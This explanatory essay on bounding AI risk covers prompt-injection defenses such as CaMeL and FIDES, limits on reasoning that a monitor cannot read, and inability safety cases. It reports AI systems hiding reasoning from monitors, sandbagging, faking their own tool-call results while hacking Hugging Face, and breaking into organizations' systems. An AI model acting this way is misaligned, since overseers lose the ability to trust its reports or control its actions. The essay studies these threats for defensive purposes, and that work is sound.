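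This reply is correct, but limits that cover every possible action tend to be too loose to rule out much. The speed of light, for example, prevents very few of the harms that AI assessors worry about. Tighter limits depend on facts about the particular setup. Suppose an agent is supposed to send one "yes" or "no" but can also choose in which of ten seconds to send it. It can then send 20 different messages, and the proof about two messages no longer applies. If the operators notice this extra channel, they can remove it by holding every answer until the ten seconds are over. They still need to list the ways a signal can leave the machine, but not everything a smarter agent might think of doing with them.

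## Treating a language model as able to output anything

A language model produces only text, which can move money or delete a file only if another program acts on it, for example by treating it as a payment request. The coarsest conservative model of an AI agent therefore assumes that the language model can write anything at any moment. Safety then depends on the surrounding programs. For the text itself, R ⊆ M holds automatically, regardless of the language model's abilities or goals, so assessors need no evidence about its training or motives. However, they need to know everything the surrounding programs can do with the text, and Anthropic's test network shows that they can be wrong about that.

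*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer service chatbot that is easy to bound in this way. It can fetch a link to the customer's last order, or direct the customer to the page for changing a password or payment details. If the software ignores any text that doesn't name one of these actions, the worst the model can do is send someone to the wrong page.

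People also want agents that read and reply to their email. A stranger can then email an instruction, such as to forward the whole inbox, and the model may obey it as if it came from the user. The software developer Simon Willison named this attack prompt injection. The computer scientist Florian Tramèr says in Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled* that models have become better at separating instructions from data but are still "very, very far from being reliable". *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues, whose attacks adapted to the defenses they faced and got past twelve recent ones.

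Designers who use the any-output model assume that every injection changes what the language model writes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state the resulting rule that once a language model has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

### A plan made before the agent reads anything

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) applies this rule to agents that use email, files and other tools. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and selects the actions to take, but never receives an email or a web page. The quarantined model processes those but cannot use tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest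 email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

1. The privileged model turns the request into a short program. The program fetches the email, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address, and sends a fixed message to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter gives the address the same label, because it came from the email.
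4. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies a policy, a short function that examines the tool call and the labels on its inputs. Here the policy allows messages only to trusted addresses, so the interpreter asks the user about any other.

Without the labels and the policy, an instruction hidden in the email could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The program would then send the message there while still following its plan. Willison credits the CaMeL paper with finding this flaw in the original two-model proposal. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain that the labels record both where each value came from and who may read it, so a policy can also stop private data from going to the wrong person.

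### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL's main guarantee is control-flow integrity. The agent makes only the tool calls in its plan, whatever the quarantined model outputs. Untrusted text can affect which branch of the plan the interpreter follows, but it can't add a new one. The policies limit the data that goes into each call, and this protection is only as good as the policies someone has written.

The values themselves can still be wrong. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that if a user asks for today's schedule to be emailed to the boss, an instruction hidden in the calendar can't change the recipient but can change the email's contents. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, so it doesn't protect someone who unknowingly pastes in an attacker's text. Tallam and Miller (2025) add in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that information can leak through side channels. For example, if the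 number of times a program contacts a website equals a secret number, the site's owner can learn the secret by counting the visits.

CaMeL treats only one of its two language models as able to output anything. It assumes that the other, the privileged model, writes a plan that serves the user. A harmful plan could contain any sequence of calls that the policies permit. CaMeL therefore protects mainly against outsiders, and an assessor who also distrusts the privileged model can rely only on the policies.

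The labels also have to account for every way information can flow. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found a flow that CaMeL misses. In a simplified version of their example, a program sets a variable to "yes", changes it to "no" if a customer's balance is low, and emails an outsider if it is still "yes". When the balance is low, the interpreter runs the change and labels the variable as secret. When the balance is high, that line never runs, so the variable keeps its public label and the email goes out, revealing to the outsider that the balance is high. A privileged model has little reason to write such a program for an honest user, but a model that can output anything might. Debenedetti and colleagues had left for future work a formal proof that could have exposed the gap.

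Conformant models of a brake's parts combine into a conformant model of the whole brake, but CaMeL's protection of individual agents does not necessarily extend to a system of them. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each used CaMeL. One agent correctly treated a piece of text as untrusted but passed it to another, which trusted it as a request from its user. An instruction hidden in the text then changed the second agent's plan. They fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In their tests, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the fix.

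### The cost in completed tasks

AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for such defenses, has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 test cases with an attack. Tallam and Miller give a 2025 figure of 67% of tasks completed with CaMeL. Two later papers that reran it report much lower figures. In *AgentSys* (2026), CaMeL, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, completed 30% of tasks, and no attack succeeded. The paper's other results imply that the same model with no defense completed between 60% and 64%. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks and again stopped every attack, while the paper's own design completed 59.

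Both papers propose designs that compete with CaMeL. The 30% probably understates what CaMeL could do with a current model, because GPT-4o-mini is small and CaMeL needs a privileged model that can write a working program without seeing the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their stricter version tended to reduce performance less as models became more capable, and only modestly for the strongest. Garby and colleagues report that turning on CaMeL's policies also halves the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completes.

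The attack counts mainly show that the code works as designed. Even for attackers who don't adapt, zero successes in 629 attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.5% at 95% confidence.

### Controlling the flow of information

Labels are also a conservative approximation, because anything the agent computes from untrusted text counts as untrusted, even if the text did no harm. For example, most addresses that a quarantined model finds in emails are genuine, so blocking one is usually a false alarm.

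*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design meant to reduce this drawback. FIDES labels data by whether it is trustworthy and who may read it, and combined data keeps the restrictions of all its sources. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. FIDES lets the planning model choose its next step after each tool result but hides untrusted results from it. If the planning model needs to know something about a hidden result, a quarantined model can answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. An injected instruction can then change the answer but can't add anything to it. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With policies enforced, it also completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o,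 and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1.

Garby and colleagues instead created a small programming language for agents and proved that its labels guarantee a form of noninterference. An outsider sees the same outcomes with the same probabilities whatever the secrets are, setting aside whether a run finishes. The proof is machine-checked and covers every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code. Their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on the banking tasks. The theorem covers only how labels spread, so a policy can still permit a call that an attacker wanted.

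Dongol points out that noninterference forbids too much, because an assistant that answers meeting requests has to reveal when its user is free. Dongol instead compares the agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and the same checks but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if it has no leaks that the imaginary agent lacks. Dongol proved that designers can ensure this by withdrawing every tool an injection could use as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, and never giving those tools back. If they withdraw the tools later, the model can use them in between.

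The proof doesn't cover every possible output, because it assumes that each injection can make only one call and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. This excludes a model that looks at a secret before deciding when to act, which a capable model could do. In another of Dongol's examples, the user approves the exact wording of each message. An injected attempt to send a secret succeeds only if the secret happens to match the approved message, which is then sent one step early. An attacker who can time the messages learns that the two matched, but the messages alone reveal nothing.

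Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole plan before it runs. One rule forbids an agent to cut a computer off from the network without approval. Their model of the plan is conservative because it lets each loop repeat any number of times, so the check may reject safe plans. If a model checker finds a path that breaks a rule, the privileged model receives a description of the path and rewrites the plan. SLAM responded to a false alarm by refining its model of the driver, but this software changes the plan until the coarse model is enough to prove it safe.

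All these policies need tool calls with a clear meaning. A call that sends money names the recipient, but a mouse click gives only a position on the screen. The same click might log in or delete a file, so a checker needs to know what the click will do to tell whether it is harmful. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a model write a branching plan for computer-use tasks in advance. The plans contained about 41 tool calls on average, compared with five for AgentDojo, and the agent kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. A fake button could still send the agent down the wrong branch.

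### Checking outputs against a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to check an AI's outputs in which the AI itself can remain a black box. The approach has three parts: a specification of which effects are acceptable, a world model that predicts the effects of the outputs, and a verifier that either proves that the outputs meet the specification or bounds the probability that they don't.

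The world model must now be conservative. R is now everything that could happen in the world after an output, and M is everything the world model allows. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all relevant future effects and, where feasible, to over-approximate them. If the world model left out a drug's side effect, the verifier could approve the drug even though its proof was valid.

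They describe a range of world models, from trained simulators that nobody can inspect to models verified against the laws of physics. Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells. They suggest modeling people as a set of possible behaviors and requiring the safety proof to hold for all of them, much as automated cars allow for every legal movement of other drivers. They also show that if the world model has a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers 1,000 steps guarantees safety with a probability of only about 37%.

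One objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI able to carry out complicated harmful plans must be operating in a world predictable enough to model. But a verifier's model has to cover the harmful results of every output it might approve, while an agent only has to predict the results of its own plan. Their better reply is that any case for safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

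Writing the specification is also difficult, because nobody has a formula for harmful text. Dalrymple and colleagues add that people disagree about what counts as harm.

### Rejecting an action if any plausible theory calls it dangerous

We may not know which world model is right. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a committee on which one member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. The average of the members' estimates of harm may be too low, but the highest estimate is at least as high as the correct one.

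The method gives each candidate theory a starting probability, its prior, and updates it to a posterior as data arrives. A guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The guardrail rejects an action if the chance of harm under any kept theory exceeds a limit. In this invented example, α is 0.005 and the limit is 5%.

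| Theory | Posterior | Combined posterior | Chance of harm | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.1% | yes |
| B | 0.080 | 0.980 | 2% | yes |
| C | 0.019 | 0.999 | 30% | yes |
| D | 0.001 | 1.000 | 90% | no |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is only 0.9%, but the guardrail rejects the action because of theory C.

Suppose the true theory has prior p, and α is less than δp for some small δ. Bengio and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate among the kept theories is never below the true chance of harm, at any time or for any action. This holds as long as the guardrail never discards the true theory. Misleading data can lower that theory's posterior, but if the data come from the true theory, 1 divided by its posterior does not rise on average. A positive quantity that doesn't rise on average has at most a δ chance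 of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. Here the starting value is 1/p, so with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior never falls below δp. Since δp is more than α and the combined posterior is never more than 1, the true theory then always passes the test.

The theorem assumes that the true theory is among the candidates and has a prior above zero. The candidates must form a finite or countable list, and each must give a definite probability of harm, so someone must first define harm. The guardrail also needs exact posteriors, which are usually too hard to compute. Bengio and colleagues expect to estimate them with neural networks, and ask how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the estimates.

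Choosing α requires some idea of p. With a million equally likely theories and δ at 0.05, α has to be below one in 20 million, so the guardrail discards very few theories until it has a lot of data. Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated game with ten possible actions, in which a reward above a threshold caused an explosion. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but also most rewards. Explosions were frequent when α was close to 1, because the guardrail rarely rejected anything. The game had 1,024 equally likely reward rules, so a 95% guarantee would need α below about 0.00005, which is at the cautious end of the range.

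*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a note on an online forum, objects that nobody can independently check the main assumption, that the true theory is among the candidates. Checking it would require showing that the system's world model is adequate, which is the problem the guarantee was meant to solve. The assumption holds in the game because the experimenters drew the true rule from the list themselves, but the objection is right for an agent in the open world, where every candidate may miss the same fact. A committee of chemists in the 1930s would probably have agreed that CFC gases were harmless, because nobody yet knew that they damage the ozone layer. Bengio and colleagues note that when observations are independent and the true theory is not among the candidates, the posterior concentrates on the candidates closest to it, but those can still underestimate the harm.

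The method does help when the right theory is on the list but the data can't identify it. Suppose one theory counts harm that occurs and another counts harm that the sensors record. Both fit the data equally well until someone tampers with the sensors. With α small enough, the guardrail very probably keeps both. If tampering is harmful under the first theory, the guardrail can reject even the first attempt at it.

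### Text that people read and act on

A program can check a payment request before it reaches the bank, but advice reaches a person as free text. Tallam and Miller give the example of a PDF with a hidden instruction to forward the file to an outside address. An agent might repeat the instruction in its summary, and the user might follow it. CaMeL doesn't inspect the text users read. Tallam and Miller suggest scanning that text for suspicious instructions, but a scanner would make errors, and Willison argues that catching 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security because attackers look for the other 1%.

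Asking the user to approve doubtful actions is a safeguard that also depends on how people respond to text. Willison warns that people who see too many such requests start approving all of them, and mentions a security researcher who fell for a fake email while jet-lagged. A proof that no payment leaves "unless the user approves it" is weak protection if the attacker can influence the text the user sees.

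If the conservative model allows the reader to do anything after reading, it can't rule out any harm that a person could cause. Designers can narrow the conservative model by restricting the text that reaches the reader. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an agent gathers invoices for an accounting department, and a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can at most pass as an invoice, which an attacker could also achieve by sending a fake one. Designers can also limit what the reader can do. If a clerk can't pay out more than $1,000 without a second signature, no text shown to the clerk alone can cause a larger payment.

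Neither restriction suits a chatbot that answers scientific questions from the public, because it has to write freely and its developer can't control what readers do with its answers. Assuming that the language model can output anything doesn't help here, since that includes correct instructions for making a biological weapon. To rule those out, the developer needs evidence about what the language model can write.

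## Bounding a network's unwritten reasoning from its architecture

A language model's architecture limits how much the model can work out before writing. To solve a hard problem, models usually write out intermediate steps, known as the chain of thought, and developers monitor this text for signs of harmful plans. A model might also plan without writing anything, using only the numbers inside its network. If the architecture limits the number of steps in this unwritten reasoning, the model has to write out part of any plan that needs more steps, and a monitor could catch it there.

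### Why a transformer has to write things down

Almost all current language models are transformers, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, the network passes lists of numbers up through a fixed stack of layers. Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, has 26 layers. Each layer can use results from earlier tokens, but only those from the layer below. Information can therefore move up the stack or forward through the text, but not back down. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a written token, which the network reads on its next pass.

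In one pass, the network can do an enormous number of calculations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. A longer prompt adds more parallel calculations but hardly lengthens the longest sequence.

### Counting the steps

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) expresses this limit as a number using circuit depth, a measure from the theory of computation. Counting layers would be simpler, but designers disagree about what counts as a layer, and some layers do more than others.

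A circuit breaks a calculation into simple operations called gates. In their version, a gate can combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a simple function such as ReLU to one number. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Many circuits can compute the same function f, and the depth of f is that of the shallowest:

depth(f) = min (over circuits C that compute f) of the longest path in C

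The definition excludes extremely large circuits. Otherwise a giant table with the answer to every possible input would make any function look shallow.

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through readable text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound on it as follows:

1. Mark the points a person can read, such as the prompt and every token the model writes.
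2. From each of these points, trace the calculation backward until every path reaches another readable point.
3. Count the steps along each path. A multiplication or a ReLU counts as one. Adding n numbers counts as log₂ n, rounded up, because a circuit can add them in pairs. Four numbers take two rounds and a thousand take ten.
4. Take the longest path.

Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output.

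| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | ReLU | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The total is 9. This is a valid upper bound because the table describes one circuit that computes the network's function, and the shallowest such circuit can't be deeper than this one. The true depth is only 1, because the definition allows a single gate to apply any function of one number that consists of well-behaved pieces, and this network has one input and an output made of straight-line segments. A single gate can't be used this way for a network with thousands of inputs, and finding the shallowest circuit for such a network is generally intractable.

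For Gemma 3, Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out bounds by hand and also wrote a program that calculates them from a network's code.

| Model | Bound by hand | Bound from the program |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | 14,856 |

In the 1B model, 22 layers attend to at most 512 tokens and take 169 steps each. The other four attend to the whole text and take 181 steps each at the maximum length of 32,768 tokens. Turning tokens into numbers and back takes another 48 steps. Doubling the length of the text would add only 8 steps to the total. The program's bounds are over a quarter higher than those from a careful hand calculation because it misses some shortcuts. But it runs in seconds, while the hand calculation can take hours.

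These bounds depend only on the architecture, so they hold whatever the network learned in training. A model may perform below its ability on a test, but it cannot make its depth look smaller by doing so.

### Designs that allow longer hidden reasoning

Other architectures let information return to the bottom of the network without passing through text, which can make the hidden chain far longer.

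| Design | Longest chain without readable text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | one pass through the layers |
| Looped transformer, which repeats its layers before writing | one pass × number of loops |
| Recurrent network, which carries hidden numbers from token to token | grows in proportion to the length of the text |
| Hidden-state reasoning, which feeds the top layer's numbers back to the bottom | one pass × number of hidden steps |
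| Memory that stores unreadable numbers between conversations | no limit from the architecture |

If one pass takes 5,000 steps, a model that reasons through 1,000 hidden states can do five million steps without writing any text. But some recurrent networks are much shallower than they look. Mamba, for example, normally updates its hidden state one token at a time, but an equivalent calculation handles all the tokens in parallel and is only moderately deeper than a transformer.

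The bound for Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma depends heavily on whether its intermediate results count as readable. The model starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 rounds. Each round passes the next a draft and, for each position in the draft, a list of numbers that nobody can read directly. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound of 608,016 if these intermediate results are unreadable. If people can read them, only one round counts and the bound falls to 23,571, close to the 21,235 for the corresponding Gemma 4 model, an ordinary transformer.

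The two DiffusionGemma figures fit a formula of 12,435 steps per round plus 11,136 one-time steps. In practice the model usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, which would give 160,000 to 210,000 steps. Engels and colleagues also found that the program overestimates the depth of mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks, because it counts a sorting step that only speeds up the computation. All three figures include this error, so the ratios between them are more uncertain than they look.

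To find out whether the intermediate numbers are readable, Engels and colleagues converted them into tokens and kept only those with a probability above 3%. This did not lower the model's scores on tests of coding, math and science. Even in the earliest rounds, more than 85% of these tokens matched or resembled a word at or near the same position in the final text. The rest could still carry reasoning that a monitor would miss.

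The final text can also omit a reasoning step. In one test, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out the next numbers, and then replaced it, so a monitor that read only the finished answer would not see the digit.

### What counts as readable text

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose rules that a company can apply before training a model. Under their rules, a point in the network counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

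- The model first learned to produce its output there by imitating material people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- The output consists only of tokens that got their meaning from that training. Invented tokens and blends of several tokens don't qualify.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as a different kind of data.

The last condition is needed because a developer could train a model to turn its internal numbers into paragraphs and back again after every pass, and the paragraphs might look like English while serving only as a code for the numbers. The rules also forbid adjusting the network during training by sending corrections back through the tokens. DiffusionGemma's intermediate numbers fail these rules, whatever tokens Engels and colleagues can extract from them, so the model is deep by this measure.

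By design, the measure excludes most of what ordinary training does to the chain of thought. A model's depth would not change if rewards for correct answers gradually turned its reasoning into gibberish, or if a company trained it to write reasoning that looked harmless. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because the legibility of a model's reasoning can only be measured after training, and they recommend tracking legibility separately.

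They also allow each gate to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. For a standard transformer with L layers, lists of d numbers and a text of S tokens, the depth is then roughly

L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

With 100 layers, d = 16,384 and about a million tokens, this gives 9,300. Doubling d adds 400, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total. For Gemma 3 1B, Sheffield and colleagues found a bound of 1,954, less than half the earlier 4,490. The reduction comes partly from the more powerful gates and partly from cleverer ways of arranging the calculation.

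No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 on this measure, and Sheffield and colleagues expect depth to grow by about 22% a year if current trends continue. A switch to hidden-state reasoning would stand out against such slow growth, but smaller differences in depth are less informative. For example, 12,200 of the steps counted for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, come from a procedure that repeatedly rescales tables of just 16 numbers. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition, because a calculation that small could not hide dangerous reasoning.

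Text that meets all the rules may still not show the model's reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a transformer could in theory hide messages in ordinary-looking text that no monitor could detect. In the tests they cite, models struggled to evade a monitor on tasks they could solve only by writing out their reasoning. Researchers can also check for a hidden code by rewording the chain of thought. If the model then does much worse, it may have been using something other than the ordinary meaning of the words.

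GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, makes this concern more pressing. The model's documentation reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can follow its reasoning, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Forkast reports that the model scored 60.9% on a measure of how well it can control its own chain of thought, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes, mostly from tests that instructed the model to evade monitors, that it could do so under adversarial conditions. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in unrelated text.

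### How much depth does harm require?

The calculation gives an upper bound on the steps a model can take without writing anything down. An inability argument also needs a lower bound on the steps a harmful plan requires, and nobody has one.

A task that seems to need many steps may have a shallow solution. Suppose 1,024 towns each have a signpost to one other town, and the task is to find where a traveler who follows the signs will be after 1,024 moves. Following the route takes 1,024 lookups in a row. A computer that works on all the towns at once can first find where two moves lead from each town, then combine those results to find where four moves lead, and so on, reaching 1,024 moves after ten rounds.

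Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures, some problems that computers can solve efficiently have no shallow circuits. One is planning a series of actions whose results are partly random. But nobody has proved these conjectures, and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 showed that such beliefs can be wrong. Even if the conjectures are true, they describe how depth grows as problems get larger, so they can't be used to determine whether a particular plan to evade a monitor takes 50 steps or 50,000.

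The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has asked specialists in circuit complexity about this question. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an online essay, quotes his summary of their view that a depth bound is useful only if it is very low. Irving calls a depth in the hundreds "a fake bound". Fabien Roger had earlier suggested a much looser threshold, which counts a model as still relying mainly on text unless it can do more than 100,000 operations in a row without it. The disagreement is hard to settle without a lower bound on the number of sequential steps that some dangerous task requires.

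A model may also need less depth than it seems, because it doesn't have to work out a whole plan in one pass. When OpenAI models hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, they faked the results of some of their own tool calls. The essay argues that a model could gain more unmonitored thinking time by faking results this way. The essay's guess is that twice GPT-4's depth would not be enough to devise a robust way to do this, but 10 or 20 times might be.

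### What models can do without writing

Astra also provides some evidence of how depth relates to ability. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), the model uses recurrent depth, the technique behind looped transformers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sebastian Raschka notes that reusing layers adds hidden computation just as extra layers do. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models, which may have been shallower than GPT-4.

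In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani asked Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol questions that chain several facts together and told them to answer immediately. One question requires the model to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Longer versions replace "Belgrade" with a description from which the model must first identify the city.

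| Starting point of the question | Astra correct | Sol correct |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The last capital city down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as Ulm's longest river | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each figure comes from only 20 or 50 attempts, but the gap is large. Subramani made up many of the questions, so the models are unlikely to have memorized the answers. The gap may exist because each loop gives the network another chance to look up a stored fact.

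*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* measures the same ability by the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time without a chain of thought. GPT-5.5's time horizon was about 3 minutes, with a wide margin of error. A direct calculation for Astra gave 2.5 hours, but this was unreliable because the model got almost everything right on ten of the task sets. So the researchers added ten imaginary sets of longer tasks, assumed that Astra would fail them all, and got 19 minutes. Their overall estimate is between 8 minutes and an hour. A commenter objected that Astra might well succeed at some of those longer tasks. This objection is serious for a safety case, because the assumed failures lower the estimate, and an argument that a model is incapable of something needs an upper bound on its ability.

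Astra's results are also uneven. It followed chains of up to ten lookups perfectly but solved only 31% of the sudoku puzzles.

A modest increase in depth might account for much of Astra's gain. Experiments with open models, described in the essay on Astra's architecture, suggested that the time horizon doubles with 1.3 times as many layers. At that rate, twice as many layers would raise it about sixfold, from 3 minutes to 19. The match with Astra's gain may be a coincidence, since those experiments had several weaknesses and OpenAI hasn't published the depth of either model. But if the relationship is even roughly right, doubling the depth would raise the time horizon considerably.

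A model's ability can also rise with almost no change in depth. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each prompt, Astra's score on competition math rose 12 percentage points from 77%. The extra tokens contained no useful information, but they gave the network more room for parallel calculation.

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five linked facts when some are obscure, compared with two or three for Sol. Subramani also guesses that simple sandbagging takes no more than three such steps. If both estimates are right, Astra could decide to fail a test without writing down any sign of the decision.

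## Arguing from failed tests that a model is unable to cause harm

Nobody can yet calculate from a model's architecture which harms it is unable to cause. Inability arguments therefore usually rely on tests. Developers test a model for dangerous abilities, and when it fails, they argue that it couldn't cause the harm. As with the tiger's jump, the tests by themselves give only a lower bound on ability.

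### Six premises

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out what the argument assumes. They compare an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant. In a control argument, the robber is capable of the theft but is in jail. For an AI system, the inability argument has six premises:

1. A red team, whose members play the part of attackers, has worked out how the system or its users could cause the harm if nobody restricted them.
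2. The team has designed proxy tasks, and a system that can't do these tasks can't carry out the harmful plans either.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which here means extra training on how to do them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
5. The system will remain incapable throughout its deployment, even if it learns or people modify it.
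6. The red team is about as good at finding harmful plans as real users and the system itself.

The red team's list of plans, and its skill at finding them, support the lower bound on what the harm requires. The system's failures on the proxy tasks, and the claims about fine-tuning and deployment, support the upper bound on what the system can do. The proxy tasks connect the two bounds only if they are no harder than causing the harm, because a system that fails a harder task may still be able to cause the harm.

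One proxy Clymer and colleagues suggest is opening an account on a website for online work. It stands in for a plan in which an AI system supports itself on the internet and accumulates money. The task is easy enough, but a system that failed it might still earn money elsewhere, so failure is only partial evidence that the system couldn't carry out the plan.

No red team will think of every harmful plan or find the best scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts). Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to show a margin of safety, for example by testing the model on much easier versions of each task. If it fails those too, better scaffolding is less likely to make it dangerous.

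They consider these tests strong evidence that is already practical to collect, but they expect the argument to stop working as AI improves. A system that could do half of a large economy's mental work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. The argument already seems to have failed for hacking. After Claude models broke into three organizations' systems during tests, Anthropic could hardly argue that the models were incapable of helping a hacker.

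### From a hacking risk to a test score

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) shows how a developer might argue that a model is unable to cause harm through hacking. It starts with the claim that deploying a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, then breaks that claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence.

The safety case treats conventional attacks separately from new kinds that AI might make possible. Nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has imagined, so the developer instead commits to watching for new kinds, revising the safety case and taking the system offline if necessary. This part of the case relies on the developer reacting in time, and it can't work for a model whose weights anyone can download.

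For conventional attacks, the argument takes several steps, and each adds a claim that could be wrong. The developer lists risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the AI to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The proxy tasks are practice exercises in finding and exploiting such weaknesses. The AI stays below the threshold if its help doesn't raise the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, the next grade of attacker.

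| Step | What the developer claims | One way it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Risk models | The list includes the easiest ways to cause serious harm | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
| Proxy tasks | A model that fails them would be little help in a real attack | Testers under commercial pressure choose tasks the model does badly on |
| Threshold | The scores separate non-experts from apprentices | Volunteers in a study are less motivated than real attackers |
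| Results | The tests brought out the model's full ability | Some attackers have better training data than the testers |

Goemans and colleagues suggest testing at least the easiest scenarios, because a system that can't manage those is unlikely to manage harder ones. This assumes that the same things are hard for models and people. If they aren't, a model might fail a scenario suited to beginners and succeed at one that only experts attempt. Engineers made the same kind of mistake when they assumed that a slow memory fetch was the worst case for a processor.

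The template also needs claims of completeness, such as the claim that the developer has considered every reason a test might understate the model's ability. Goemans and colleagues leave several of these claims as assumptions and call uncertainty about completeness "perhaps the core challenge" for such safety cases.

### What a hundred failures show

Suppose testers set a model a dangerous task 100 times and it never succeeds. If its chance of success is p on each try, and the tries are independent, the probability of 100 failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This equals 5% when p is 2.95%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3%. After n failures and no successes, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/n.

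Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that "95% confidence" in such a calculation means that a model with a success rate above 3% would have had at most a 5% chance of failing every time. The probability that the rate is below 3% also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand, so it need not be 95%.

A 3% success rate is not low for a dangerous task. A model with that rate has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 further tries, and 100 failures in testing can't rule out such a model.

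A deployed model may face far more attempts than that. Suppose its users will make a total of 100,000 attempts, and the developer wants the chance of even one success to be below 1%. The success rate per attempt then has to be below about one in ten million. To show this with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 30 million test attempts in a row to fail.

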